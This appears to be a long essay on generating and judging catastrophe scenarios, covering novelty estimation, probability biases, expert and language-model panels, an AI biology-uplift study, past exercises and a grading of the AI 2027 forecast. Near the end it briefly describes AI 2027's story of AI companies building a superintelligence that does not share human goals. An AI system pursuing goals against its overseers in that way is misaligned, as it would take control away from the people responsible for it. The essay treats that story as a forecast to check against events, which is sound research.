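This is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, crediting the basic idea to Alan Turing. It works because a scenario would have been new, had it arrived last, only if no other scenario in the pile is of the same type. There are *f*₁ such scenarios, so the share that would have been new is *f*₁ / *n*.

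The algebra gives the same result. If type *i* turns up with probability *p*ᵢ, the expected number of types seen exactly once in *n* scenarios is the sum of *n* *p*ᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all types. Dividing by *n* leaves the sum of *p*ᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance that the last scenario is of a type absent from the first *n* − 1. In a large collection, this is almost the same as the chance that the next scenario will be of a new type.

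Suppose 200 entries from people include 40 types that appear only once, and 200 outputs from a model include ten such types. The chance that the next entry or output is a new type is then 40/200, or 20 per cent, for people and 10/200, or 5 per cent, for the model. To find a new type, the organiser would have to read about five more human entries or about 20 more model outputs.

The model could still be the cheaper source. Terwiesch and colleagues put the usual cost of an idea from people in a company at tens to hundreds of dollars. If a human entry costs $100 to obtain, any scenario costs $20 to check, and finding a new type takes five human entries or 20 model scenarios, a new type costs about $600 from people (5 × $120) and $400 from the model (20 × $20). Both costs rise as new types become rarer.

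These figures are less precise than they look. If another 20 types appeared twice among the human entries and another 10 appeared twice among the model outputs, the usual 95 per cent margins would be about 8 percentage points for people and 5 for the model. The true chances could then easily be 12 per cent for people and 10 per cent for the model.

The estimate also assumes that each scenario comes independently from the same source and that the chances of each type stay the same throughout. These assumptions fail if people read one another's entries in a public thread, if a big news story breaks halfway through a contest, or if the model or prompt changes. A blind generator with fixed instructions fits them well, because no draft depends on an earlier one. But the organiser must count the drafts before the critic removes repeats, because nearly every type in the filtered collection would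 appear only once. The estimate would then be close to 100 per cent even if the generator had few new types left to produce.

The organiser also needs a consistent definition of a type. If any difference in detail makes a new type, every scenario is unique and the estimate is again 100 per cent. If the types are very broad, such as "infrastructure fails", the estimate soon falls to zero. When people are compared with a model, the same coders should sort both sets of scenarios into the same types without knowing which scenarios came from the model.

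The most important limitation is that a low estimate means only that this source has little new to offer. In GPT-4's ten stories about well-being, three of the four types of harm appeared at least twice each, and the fourth, physical harm, never appeared. Because no type appeared exactly once, the estimate would have been zero despite the missing type. Ten stories are far too few for a reliable estimate, and some involved more than one harm, but a larger sample could give the same misleading result if the model almost never wrote about physical harm.

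More output from the same model closes such gaps slowly. Terwiesch and colleagues measured how far each of the students' 200 ideas was from the nearest GPT-4o idea. Raising the number of GPT-4o ideas from 100 to 1,000 cut the average distance by about an eighth, from 0.546 to 0.478. For the hardest student idea to match, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711. When the estimate for a model falls to a few per cent, an organiser can try a small batch from another source, such as 50 scenarios from pharmacists and water engineers, and count how many are of types not yet in the collection. If ten are, the new source's rate is 20 per cent, four times the model's rate in the example.

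## Studies of how people judge whether a scenario is plausible

Most people who screen submitted scenarios for plausibility will start with how convincing each one seems. Experiments since the early 1980s have shown that a story seems more convincing when its parts fit together well, so adding a detail can make a scenario seem more likely even though it lowers the scenario's probability.

### Why detail persuades

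For any cause and outcome,

P(cause and outcome) ≤ P(outcome),

because every case in which both happen is also a case in which the outcome happens. People who judge the pair more probable than the outcome alone are making an error called the conjunction fallacy.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983 that professional forecasters, too, judge an outcome together with a possible cause to be more probable than the outcome alone. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. Some estimated the probability of an outcome in 1983, and others estimated the probability of the same outcome together with a possible cause. The researchers had given similar questions to 245 Canadian students that April.

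| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecasters** | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and they suspend relations: 0.47% |
| **Forecasters** | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |
| **Students** | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people: 3.1% |

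The figures are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. Tversky and Kahneman thought people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than how likely both are together. The invasion of Poland was improbable, but a diplomatic break would have been a natural result, and the high probability of a break after an invasion raised the estimate for the pair.

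People more often make the error of judging two events together more probable than one of them alone when the events seem linked. When 115 students chose the more probable of two statements about a randomly selected man, 58 per cent thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, the share making the error fell to 29 per cent. In crime stories, adding a motive tended to raise the judged probability if the motive was reasonable, fairly likely and not something people would have thought of themselves. Organisers want scenarios with the same qualities, so screeners may overestimate the probability of the best entries most.

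A more charitable explanation of the forecasters' answers is that each person saw only one version of the question, so mentioning Poland may have reminded some people of a danger that the others had overlooked. In that case 0.14 per cent was too low, and 0.47 per cent may not have been too high. This can't explain the heart-attack answers, because those students saw both statements together. But the purpose of collecting scenarios is to remind people of overlooked dangers, so a screener who finds a scenario persuasive should also raise their estimate for the general outcome, which can't be less probable than one particular way of reaching it.

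Rewording the question may reduce such errors. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that they can disappear when people think in frequencies instead of probabilities, according to *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, a post on Jason Collins's blog. Asking for percentages isn't enough. Of another 147 students, 65 per cent still gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had heart attacks than for all men who had had heart attacks. A screener could instead imagine 1,000 regions with a three-week power cut and count those in which the story comes true.

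Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probability.

### What happens when people imagine many scenarios

Dividing an outcome into several possibilities can also inflate its probability. Tversky and Derek Koehler explained why in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of one event can get different answers. If *s* is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for a description, then

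judged probability of H rather than A = *s*(H) / [*s*(H) + *s*(A)].

Suppose an official has evidence of strength 2 that the water supply will fail in a long power cut, and evidence of strength 8 that it will hold. The official will put the chance of failure at 2/10, or 20 per cent. A colleague then asks about failure "because the pumps stop, because treatment chemicals run out, or for any other reason". The event is the same, but the examples bring more evidence to mind. If the strength of the evidence for failure rises to 4, the estimate becomes 4/12, or 33 per cent. Listing several ways for the supply to hold would have lowered the estimate instead.

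The theory implies that people's estimates for two exhaustive alternatives will add up to 100 per cent, but *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* (Idson, Krantz and colleagues) reports totals both above and below that.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a much larger distortion among political experts, which he describes in *Expert Political Judgment*. His almost 20-year project had found that "foxes", who combine many small and sometimes conflicting ideas, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. He then gave some of the experts a scenario exercise. According to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review on Collins's blog, they first estimated whether Canada would break up, and their probabilities added up to 1, as they should. When they then considered more specific futures, with different combinations of election results, referendum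 results, economic conditions and levels of acrimony, the probabilities added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among the foxes.

Scaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 doesn't restore the original judgement. Suppose an expert starts with a 20 per cent chance of a break-up. After the exercise, the break-up scenarios add up to 0.90 and the others to 0.68. Dividing both by the total of 1.58 gives a 57 per cent chance of a break-up. In Tetlock's exercise, foxes who adjusted their figures this way ended up no more accurate than hedgehogs.

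The economist Bryan Caplan, who discusses the same chapter in *Mind Wide Open*, adds that Tetlock ran a similar exercise about the Japanese economy. The experts raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen, and the foxes who specialised in the subject were affected most. An organiser would most want these people as screeners, because they are open-minded and know the field.

The totals are stronger evidence than the loss of accuracy, because probabilities that add up to 1.58 are wrong whatever happens. The loss of accuracy comes from only two topics, and it depends on how events turned out. If Canada had broken up, the experts who had raised that probability would have looked more accurate.

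### Can a longer list of risks be reassuring?

The software researcher Magne Jørgensen, in *Identification of More Risks Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism of and Over-Confidence*, reports four experiments that suggest the opposite. In three, software developers estimated how much work a small project would take and how likely it was to succeed. In the fourth, project managers estimated the chance that a conference would succeed. Before estimating, a randomly chosen half of the participants named only a few risks, while the other half spent longer identifying risks and usually listed more.

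| Participants | Median hours of work: short list | Longer list | Median chance of success: short list | Longer list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **52 developers, Ukraine** | 160 | 150 | 80% | 80% |
| **49 developers, Vietnam** | 120 | 80 | 80% | 85% |
| **50 developers, Poland** | 316 | 200 | 70% | 80% |
| **29 project managers, Norway** | – | – | 55% | 70% |

People who gave extra attention to risks were more optimistic, although four companies that had previously built almost the same system as in the Polish experiment had needed a median of about 700 hours. Most of the differences, taken individually, could be due to chance. The one-sided p-values for the chance of success were 0.10, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.3. Combining them with Stouffer's method, a standard way of pooling such tests, gives about 0.02. That is reasonable evidence of an effect in these conditions, where people were hurried and Jørgensen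 had deliberately chosen projects with no hidden difficulties.

He suggests that people judge the total risk by how they feel after making the list. They tend to begin with the worst risk, so the last one they think of is usually mild. In the Polish experiment, 15 developers who made a longer list rated their first risk as highly severe, but only three gave their last one that rating. Struggling to think of another risk may also reassure them.

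Tetlock's experts gave each scenario a separate probability, and the total was too high. Jørgensen's participants gave one overall figure by intuition while a mild risk was fresh in their minds. Schneier expected the reverse for terrorist plots, where the later ideas are scarier, and Tetlock's exercise offers some indirect support for this. An organiser can most safely conclude that imagining scenarios can distort estimates in either direction, depending on what people imagine last and how they report their judgement.

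Jørgensen recommends first estimating the work as if nothing much will go wrong, then adding the expected effect of each listed risk and finally an allowance for unknown ones. A longer list then always raises the estimate. Before reading any entries, screeners could similarly write down how often comparable disasters have happened.

Training can help too. The Good Judgment Project, in which Tetlock took part, competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The project randomly assigned its forecasters to one of two courses, each about 45 minutes long, or to no training (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). In the first year, 1,593 forecasters took part, not counting people who traded in prediction markets. Scenario training taught people to imagine more futures and use decision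 trees. Probability training taught them to look at how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence.

The project measured accuracy by the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened. Someone who gives a 90 per cent chance to an event scores

(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02

if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. For people working alone, forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question scored 0.40 on average without training, 0.40 with scenario training and 0.36 with probability training. Over the whole first year, scenario training was better than none (p < 0.001) and probability training was better still (p = 0.026). The project dropped scenario training in the second year.

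This doesn't contradict Tetlock's earlier result, because the scenario course also warned people against incoherent scenarios and against probabilities that add up to more than 1, which was the mistake his experts had made. Mellers and colleagues didn't test whether the benefit came from the scenarios or from the warnings. Their questions also stayed open for only about 100 days on average and were about political events, which have more precedents than catastrophes do.

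### Taking a scenario apart

Screeners can rely less on their impression of a story by judging its steps separately. Suppose that a contributor to the regional government's study of a three-week power cut predicts an outbreak of disease from bad water. The story has six steps:

1. The backup generator at the pumping station runs out of fuel.
2. No fuel delivery arrives in time.
3. The reservoir runs dry.
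4. Neighbouring districts can't send enough clean water.
5. Many people drink from untreated sources.
6. The water makes large numbers of them ill.

A screener judges plausibility by looking for any step that couldn't happen. For example, a scenario might have a pump failure cut off a town's water when the reservoir could feed the town by gravity for a month. One impossible step is enough to reject the scenario as written, though a contributor may be able to repair it.

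To judge probability, the screener needs a number for each step. If each has a probability of 0.8 once the earlier steps have happened, the whole sequence has a probability of

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26.

The story therefore fails about three times out of four, although every step is likely. If the probability of each step were 0.7, the probability of the whole story would be 0.12, and at 0.9 it would be 0.53, so a panel that is slightly too pessimistic or optimistic about every step can be badly wrong about the whole.

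But the government is worried about the outbreak, which could come about in other ways. Sewage pumps might fail and contaminate wells, or the treatment works might run out of chemicals. If there are three independent routes and each has a probability of 0.26, the chance that at least one leads to an outbreak is

1 − (1 − 0.26)³ ≈ 0.60.

A screener who had analysed only the first story would have estimated the danger at less than half of that. Tversky and Kahneman similarly warned that thinking in scenarios makes an outcome reached by a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways.

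People often fail to notice missing routes to an outcome. In one test, researchers asked experienced mechanics to imagine 100 cases in which a car wouldn't start and divide them among the possible causes. Some mechanics saw a diagram with seven groups of causes, the last being "all other problems". Others saw a version without three of the groups. They should have moved all the cases from the missing groups to "all other problems", but in such tests people move too few. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject made a smaller error but didn't eliminate it. An expert can therefore check every step in a diagram and still underestimate the danger because the diagram seems complete.

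Multiplying probabilities also gives the wrong answer if the steps are correlated and the experts have judged each one on its own. Suppose the region is equally likely to be well or badly prepared. If it is well prepared, each of the six steps has a probability of 0.65. If it is badly prepared, each has a probability of 0.95. The average is still 0.8, but the probability of the whole sequence is

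½ × 0.65⁶ + ½ × 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.41,

instead of 0.26. Bad preparation makes all the failures likely at once. The same thing happens if one skilled attacker is responsible for every step of a plot. Steps can also be negatively correlated. If the empty generator alerts the emergency services, the later failures become less likely and simple multiplication overstates the danger. Asking for the probability of each step given the previous ones deals with both problems, provided the experts really do imagine that the earlier steps have happened.

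Routes can be correlated too. If three routes each had a probability of 0.41 and were independent, the chance of an outbreak would be 0.79. But if preparation affects all three routes in the same way, the chance is only about 0.60, because a well-prepared region will probably avoid all of them. In this example the two corrections happen to cancel out, giving the same answer as treating everything as independent, but they usually won't.

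An organiser should start with the outcome, ask different people for routes to it, and mark the steps that several routes share. The final probability estimate will still be rough, but the list shows where more evidence would change it most.

### Trying it out

Evidence sometimes comes from a direct test, in which people attempt one of the steps under controlled conditions. The best-known example is the Nth Country Experiment, which the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran from May 1964 to April 1967. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory wanted to know what a few capable physicists could do if they were unfamiliar with nuclear weapons and had access only to unclassified technology, so it asked them for a credible weapon design.

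The laboratory began with two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. A third joined in 1965, and one of the first two left the next year. They could use published literature and unclassified computing help, but no classified information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, because managers feared that a raised eyebrow might show them they were on the right track. The work took three years instead of the expected one.

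The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, reports that the experiment's editor, James Frank, called the experiment a success and that a State Department notice described the design as workable. Frank did not think just any three physicists could have done it, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, argued that there was no evidence the design would have worked. In the published part of the laboratory's own review, detailed calculations differ from two of the physicists' figures, and the reviewers call the physicists' confidence unwarranted. Statements the Archive has since published weaken Wellerstein's argument, but they are summaries by officials presenting or announcing the results, and the technical conclusions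 remain secret. The experiment is good evidence that talented newcomers could get a long way with published material, though it is a poor guide to how well their weapon would have performed.

It also tested only one step, and a country would still have had to obtain the nuclear material and build the weapon. The experiment's cost estimate assumed factories and a staff of several hundred, and the Archive considers access to nuclear material the most important barrier. People who cite the experiment as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to make are treating one step as the whole scenario.

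The laboratory planned for secrecy from the start. The physicists held security clearances because any weapon design they produced would be secret by law as soon as they wrote it down. After finishing, two of them toured government agencies and laboratories with a briefing styled as a television news programme. The public could learn only that the physicists had used unclassified sources and had succeeded. When the government later released the reports, censors removed even the list of published works the physicists had read, because another designer could have used it to find the relevant public sources.

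Recent tests measure uplift by comparing people with and without a tool. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) reports a study of 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, from subjects such as philosophy and English, alternated between working with language models and working with the internet alone. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each worked under one of these conditions and typically completed one long task. All the work was on a computer, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

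Access to models raised average accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. The researchers call this 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about three and a half. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio, from 2.63 to 6.87, leaves little doubt that the models helped. On three of the four sets of questions that experts had also answered, the novices with models did better than the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI help. About 90 per cent of the participants with models showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

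Models made no clear difference on one set of long tasks, for which both groups had received a key published paper. This suggests that some of the benefit on other tasks came from models helping participants find the right information. Participants were also overconfident. When they said they were completely certain, those with models scored about 45 per cent and those without scored about 35 per cent. The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them.

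The study has some weaknesses as a test of a catastrophe scenario. Ten people supplied all the results for the written questions, and a larger, more varied group might have done better or worse. Nobody did any laboratory work, and Zhang and colleagues say it is urgent to find out how the results would carry over to it. But the models dated from the first half of 2025 and much stronger ones now exist, so the measured uplift on such tasks is probably out of date.

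### When the test is part of the danger

Testing whether something dangerous can be done may require someone to do part of it. If the test succeeds, the organiser has people who know how to do that part, a written record of the method and evidence that it works. A failed test can also help an attacker, because it rules out one approach. A biology quiz creates little new danger but is weak evidence of what someone could do in a laboratory. A realistic attempt would be better evidence, but it would also produce more knowledge that an attacker could use.

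Publishing only the result still carries a risk. Livermore's announcement that newcomers had succeeded with open sources could have encouraged another government to try, even without any details of the design. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their paper is an attention hazard, since readers learn from it that models can replace some expertise. They published averages without operational detail, arguing that governments need to know and that concealment would delay safeguards.

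An organiser can reduce the danger by testing harmless substitutes, giving separate steps to people who don't know the whole scenario, and deciding before anyone starts who may see the results. However, separating the steps can hide correlations between them. For the worst scenarios, there may be no realistic test worth running, and the organiser will then have to rely on experts' judgement.

### Asking a panel

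The Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, is a common way to collect such judgements. Experts read the same briefing, then separately write down their estimates and reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers, usually over two or three rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or talkative member to dominate, as some players did in Sandia's game. A three-round study typically takes three to four months, and experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. A US assessment of accident risks at five nuclear plants used several hundred experts and took years.

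Lorenz and Fritz tested panels of language models in *Scalable Delphi* (February 2026). They gave five copies of a model different professional backgrounds, such as malware analyst or compliance officer, and had another copy act as facilitator. Because nobody knows the true probability of most catastrophes, they first tested the panels on quantities they could check. Panels estimated how often an AI agent would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, after seeing the results for other agents. For the two leading models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, estimates correlated with actual results at 0.91 to 0.98, with average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Hiding the names of the agents and tests removed most of this accuracy.

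The panel's task was easier than estimating the probability of a new catastrophe, for which there is no table of similar results. On one test, the largest errors came when the missing agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. Estimates for unprecedented disasters always go beyond the known cases in this way.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated studies that had used human experts. In one, two human panels had estimated how likely attackers were to develop malware successfully with AI help, and their answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's panel differed from the first human panel by 5.0 points and Claude's by 12.8. This is encouraging, but agreeing with one human panel doesn't show that an estimate is right when the two human panels differed so much. For the contribution of melting ice sheets to sea level in 2050 under high warming, both models' median estimates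 were about half the human panel's.

Agreement within the panels is also a poor guide. In a study of ransomware, copies of the same model with different professional backgrounds differed by 2.4 points per question in the first round, and by only 0.5 after reading the summary. Different models given the same background still differed by 4.4 points after the summary. An invented job title therefore adds little independent judgement. On the checkable tasks, the panellists' uncertainty ranges contained the true answer only 39 to 80 per cent of the time. An organiser would learn more about the uncertainty from first-round answers by several different models.

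One advantage of model panels is that they are cheap to question. In the ransomware study, their estimates of the money attackers would receive were much too low. The written reasoning showed that four of the five panellists in each panel had included victims who paid nothing in their averages, although the question was about those who paid. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran it again, which brought most of the estimates close to the human ones. Reconvening human experts to correct a misunderstanding would have been slow and expensive.

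A panel of either kind also has to read the scenario, and using a commercial model usually means sending the text to an outside company. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, did about as well as the leading models on the checkable tasks, so an organiser with suitable computers could keep the work in-house.

Panels are best at estimating the probabilities of steps that somebody has already listed. If the briefing on the power cut describes only the pumping station, a panel can estimate all six steps accurately and still give the government a 0.26 risk of an outbreak when the true risk is 0.60. The facilitator should therefore ask each panellist for other routes to the same outcome before asking for any probabilities, and add any new routes to the briefing for the next round.

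## Exercises and forecasts of threats compared with what happened

Some scenarios are now old enough to compare with real events, which is a better test than any panel's opinion. The comparison measures both the share of imagined threats that later happen and the share of real disasters that somebody imagined beforehand. A planner who listed every conceivable disaster would score perfectly on the second measure but very poorly on the first. Neither measure shows whether imagining a threat did any good.

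Most of the evidence comes from exercises that officials wrote for themselves and from forecasts by specialists, so it is more useful for judging structured imagination in general than novelists or the public.

### Hurricane Pam and Katrina

In 1999 officials began asking for federal help to plan for a catastrophic hurricane in New Orleans. After nearly five years of delays, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) provided the money in 2004. The planners based their work on an invented storm, Hurricane Pam, a slow-moving Category 3 hurricane whose effects they drew from scientific research. Hurricane Katrina struck the following year, in August 2005.

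A US Senate committee concluded in *Hurricane Katrina* (2006) that the Pam scenario had foreshadowed most of Katrina's impacts. FEMA warned in its own slides that Katrina could be worse than Pam. The exercise had led to draft plans from early 2005, but they were incomplete when the storm arrived. Some officials used ideas from the drafts, with some success in critical parts of the response. Many of the exercise's other warnings had little or no effect.

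House investigators called 9/11 a failure of imagination and Katrina "a failure of initiative", according to a CNN report reposted on the blog This Modern World. The description of Katrina fits, because the danger to New Orleans was well known, including at the White House. The description of 9/11 is too simple, since officials had already imagined aircraft being used as weapons.

Pam therefore gave planners an accurate and detailed scenario, but for a threat they already recognised. They needed more money and time to finish preparing for it. Nobody can say how much worse the response would have been without the drafts.

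### Pandemic exercises before COVID-19

Between January and August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a series of exercises on pandemic influenza. A presentation from the City of Chicago (2019) describes the series growing from a tabletop discussion among HHS staff to sessions with Illinois officials and federal agencies, and then to a four-day exercise in August called Crimson Contagion. The simulated disease was a form of H7N9 bird flu that keeps spreading between people. According to HuffPost, tourists in the scenario carry it out of China, and by the time officials declare a pandemic, 47 days after the first outbreak, they expect 110 million Americans to fall ill.

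The resemblance to COVID-19 is striking but not very surprising. The planners chose influenza, as planners usually do because it has caused several pandemics, but COVID-19 is caused by a coronavirus.

HuffPost also relays a New York Times report that a draft assessment had found the country unprepared and that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons. However, the administration had very little time, since the final exercise ended on 16 August, about four and a half months before China reported the first cluster of cases. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) is dated January 2020, and its first three findings concern legal authorities, funding and planning, which a government can rarely fix in a few months. An exercise has to come well before a disaster to be much use, but organisers can't know when the disaster will happen.

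British planners also concentrated on influenza. They relied on a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a description of the worst plausible form of a risk, which departments use to decide how much to prepare for. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (July 2024) found five flaws in this approach, summarised in NHS Providers' *UK Covid-19 public inquiry module 1 report* (2024). Two of these were that planners relied too much on a single scenario, pandemic influenza, and that they focused on dealing with the effects of a disease instead of preventing its spread.

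The Inquiry did not accept that COVID-19 was unforeseeable. Two earlier coronavirus diseases, Sars and Mers, had shown that another coronavirus outbreak could become a pandemic. The health department and the government's emergency planning secretariat made "a fundamental error" by leaving this scenario out of the risk assessments, according to passages quoted in *UK Government 'failed' public leading to more deaths, Covid-19 inquiry finds* (2024). Before 2020, nobody had held an exercise on mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or lockdowns.

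The two flaws are probably connected. Designers who copy an example tend to copy its omissions too, and planners who don't expect to contain a disease have little reason to practise containing it. British planners foresaw a pandemic, so by a loose standard they named the right threat, but they chose their defences based on details they got wrong.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended replacing single worst cases with a wider range of scenarios that represent the different risks. It also blamed groupthink among officials and their advisers. Its chair, Baroness Hallett, wanted outside red teams to challenge the evidence, policies and advice, according to The Independent's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry report calls for ‘radical reform’ in pandemic planning* (2024). A red team might well have asked why the plans covered only influenza, because Sars and Mers were public knowledge. But the recommendation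 to use red teams rests on the Inquiry's judgement about one failure, not on a comparison of governments with and without them.

The government published its response in January 2025 and held a national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, that autumn. An exercise can reveal gaps in a plan, but one built around a single disease doesn't address the Inquiry's main objection. Plans for diseases that spread in different ways would be a better sign of change.

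### A list of threats graded ten years later

The Hurricane Pam and Crimson Contagion exercises are famous because a real hurricane and a real pandemic followed. Measuring a hit rate fairly requires somebody to list threats in advance and later check every item. Conservation scientists have done this with horizon scans, organised searches for emerging issues that few people have noticed.

In the first global conservation scan, in 2009, specialists chose 15 topics that were poorly known but could have large effects on biodiversity. Ten years later, William Sutherland and colleagues (2019) reviewed how each topic had developed and asked 12 conservation organisations about their awareness of and involvement in the topics. Five topics, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged.

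The hit rate is therefore a third by a strict standard and almost three quarters (11 of 15) if moderate effects count. With so few topics, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the strict figure is about 15 to 58 per cent. Some of the reviewers had helped to write the list they were grading, and they had no list chosen by other means to compare it with. The hit rate also doesn't measure how many important developments the scan missed.

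Even so, three in 15 is a modest number of false alarms for a search that deliberately looked for obscure subjects. It was also cheap, with a total budget of £9,000 a year, according to the organisers' post *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019) on The Applied Ecologist's Blog. In their experience the most successful issues are often specific, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic. This is consistent with the rule that extra detail makes a scenario less probable, because the lionfish issue is a single precise claim, whereas a movie plot needs a long series of events to happen as described.

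Sutherland and colleagues found that organisations had become more aware of most of the topics, though they may have learned about microplastics from the news rather than the scan. Another review, *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, compared how relevant people considered each question with the number of review publications about it. Some questions considered highly relevant, many about freshwater ecosystems, had received relatively little attention in ten years, which suggests that putting a subject on a list doesn't ensure that anyone works on it.

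### Why successes are easier to remember

Successful predictions become stories, while failed ones usually disappear. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, is unusual because it grades all its predictions in public. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. Suppose a reader remembers all the successes but only a tenth of the failures. Leaving out the partial successes, the reader would remember a hit rate of

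33 / (33 + 2.3) ≈ 93 per cent,

when the real figure is 33/56, or 59 per cent. These predictions covered only the next 12 months and were mostly about ordinary industry events, so the rate for catastrophes is probably much lower.

Selection bias can also make chance look like foresight. Suppose governments hold 20 large exercises, and each has a 5 per cent chance of resembling some disaster in the next two years by coincidence. The chance that at least one will look prophetic is

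1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent.

If one of 20 scenarios later resembles a real event, journalists will write about that one and ignore the other 19. To correct for this, an organiser needs to keep a dated list of every scenario it considered, including the rejected ones, and decide beforehand what would count as a match. The list may be hazardous, but a trusted reviewer could grade it in private and publish only the totals.

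### How AI scenario games work

Researchers have used role-playing games to explore how governments and companies might behave as AI improves. One of the best documented is Intelligence Rising, which researchers in Oxford and Cambridge developed from 2017 onwards. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

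Players usually form four teams, two representing states such as the US and China and two representing technology companies. Each turn covers about two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among the technologies on a predefined chart. Teams commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen, and can keep some moves secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice, and announces new problems caused by AI. Each team has its own goals, but the game can end with every team losing.

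In the games, players often stole AI models or research secrets from one another. Companies tended to get ahead of governments, whose policies came too late. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators offered that choice in almost every game.

These results are hard to interpret because the designers built some of them into the game. They arranged for companies to race ahead unless governments acted early, so it is not independent evidence that companies usually raced ahead. The refusal to delay is more informative because players made that choice themselves, but people with nothing at stake may take risks that real executives would avoid. The three facilitators had helped design the game and co-wrote the study, and they had written records for only 17 of the 43 games.

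The game got the speed of AI progress roughly right, partly by accident. Its designers had made progress faster than they expected it to be, to show players that it might surprise them and to keep world politics recognisable throughout the game. By 2024 the game's speed had proved more accurate than the designers' own estimates. They had not anticipated the importance of start-ups, and the companies in the game were large firms such as Alphabet and Microsoft. Nor had they specifically foreseen ChatGPT.

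Running the games made the facilitators much more worried that an AI race could lead to war. They may have learned something about how rivals behave. But Tetlock's experts also raised their probability estimates after imagining detailed futures, so the facilitators' increased worry isn't good evidence that the danger is greater.

### Grading "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, is a month-by-month story in which AI companies automate their own research and, by the end of 2027, create a superintelligence that does not share human goals. It draws on trends, expert feedback and wargames. In the wargames, players took roles such as company leader or government official, and sometimes played the AI systems, deciding what each would do next. This let the writers see where their plot required somebody to act implausibly.

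*AI 2027* also included numbers that readers could check. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project published its own assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which compares how long each change took with how long the story had allowed. If the story allows six months for a change that takes eight, the pace is 75 per cent. The project updated the assessment that August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

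| Subject | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Best score on a software test, mid-2025** | 85% | 74.5% |
| **Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025** | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| **Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation** | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| **Leading company's advantage over US rivals, late 2025** | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| **China merges its AI projects, mid-2026** | Yes | No sign of it by August 2026 |

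The overall pace in February was about 65 per cent, and the writers considered most of their descriptive predictions on schedule. They calculated the 65 per cent by giving each category of prediction equal weight. A simple average of all 15 predictions would have given 75 per cent. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which had mostly grown as predicted. It is mildly reassuring that the writers chose the method with the lower result, since they were grading their own predictions.

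In August they estimated 70 to 90 per cent, but the two grades aren't directly comparable. They had dropped some old predictions, including one of the worst misses, the software test in the table, and some about computing power that had gone better, so the net effect is unclear. They said their biggest error was their prediction about public concern over AI, though they wondered whether they had chosen the wrong survey to measure it.

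Forecasters at FutureSearch had studied the writers' models before publication and thought the scenario far-fetched. A year later, they found that many specific predictions were "scarily close" to reality. Their change of mind is useful evidence because they had expected slower progress, but it isn't a systematic grade. Another project, *AI 2027 Tracker*, has a page for each prediction with evidence for and against it. Its creator has no connection with the writers but uses their grading as one of several reference points.

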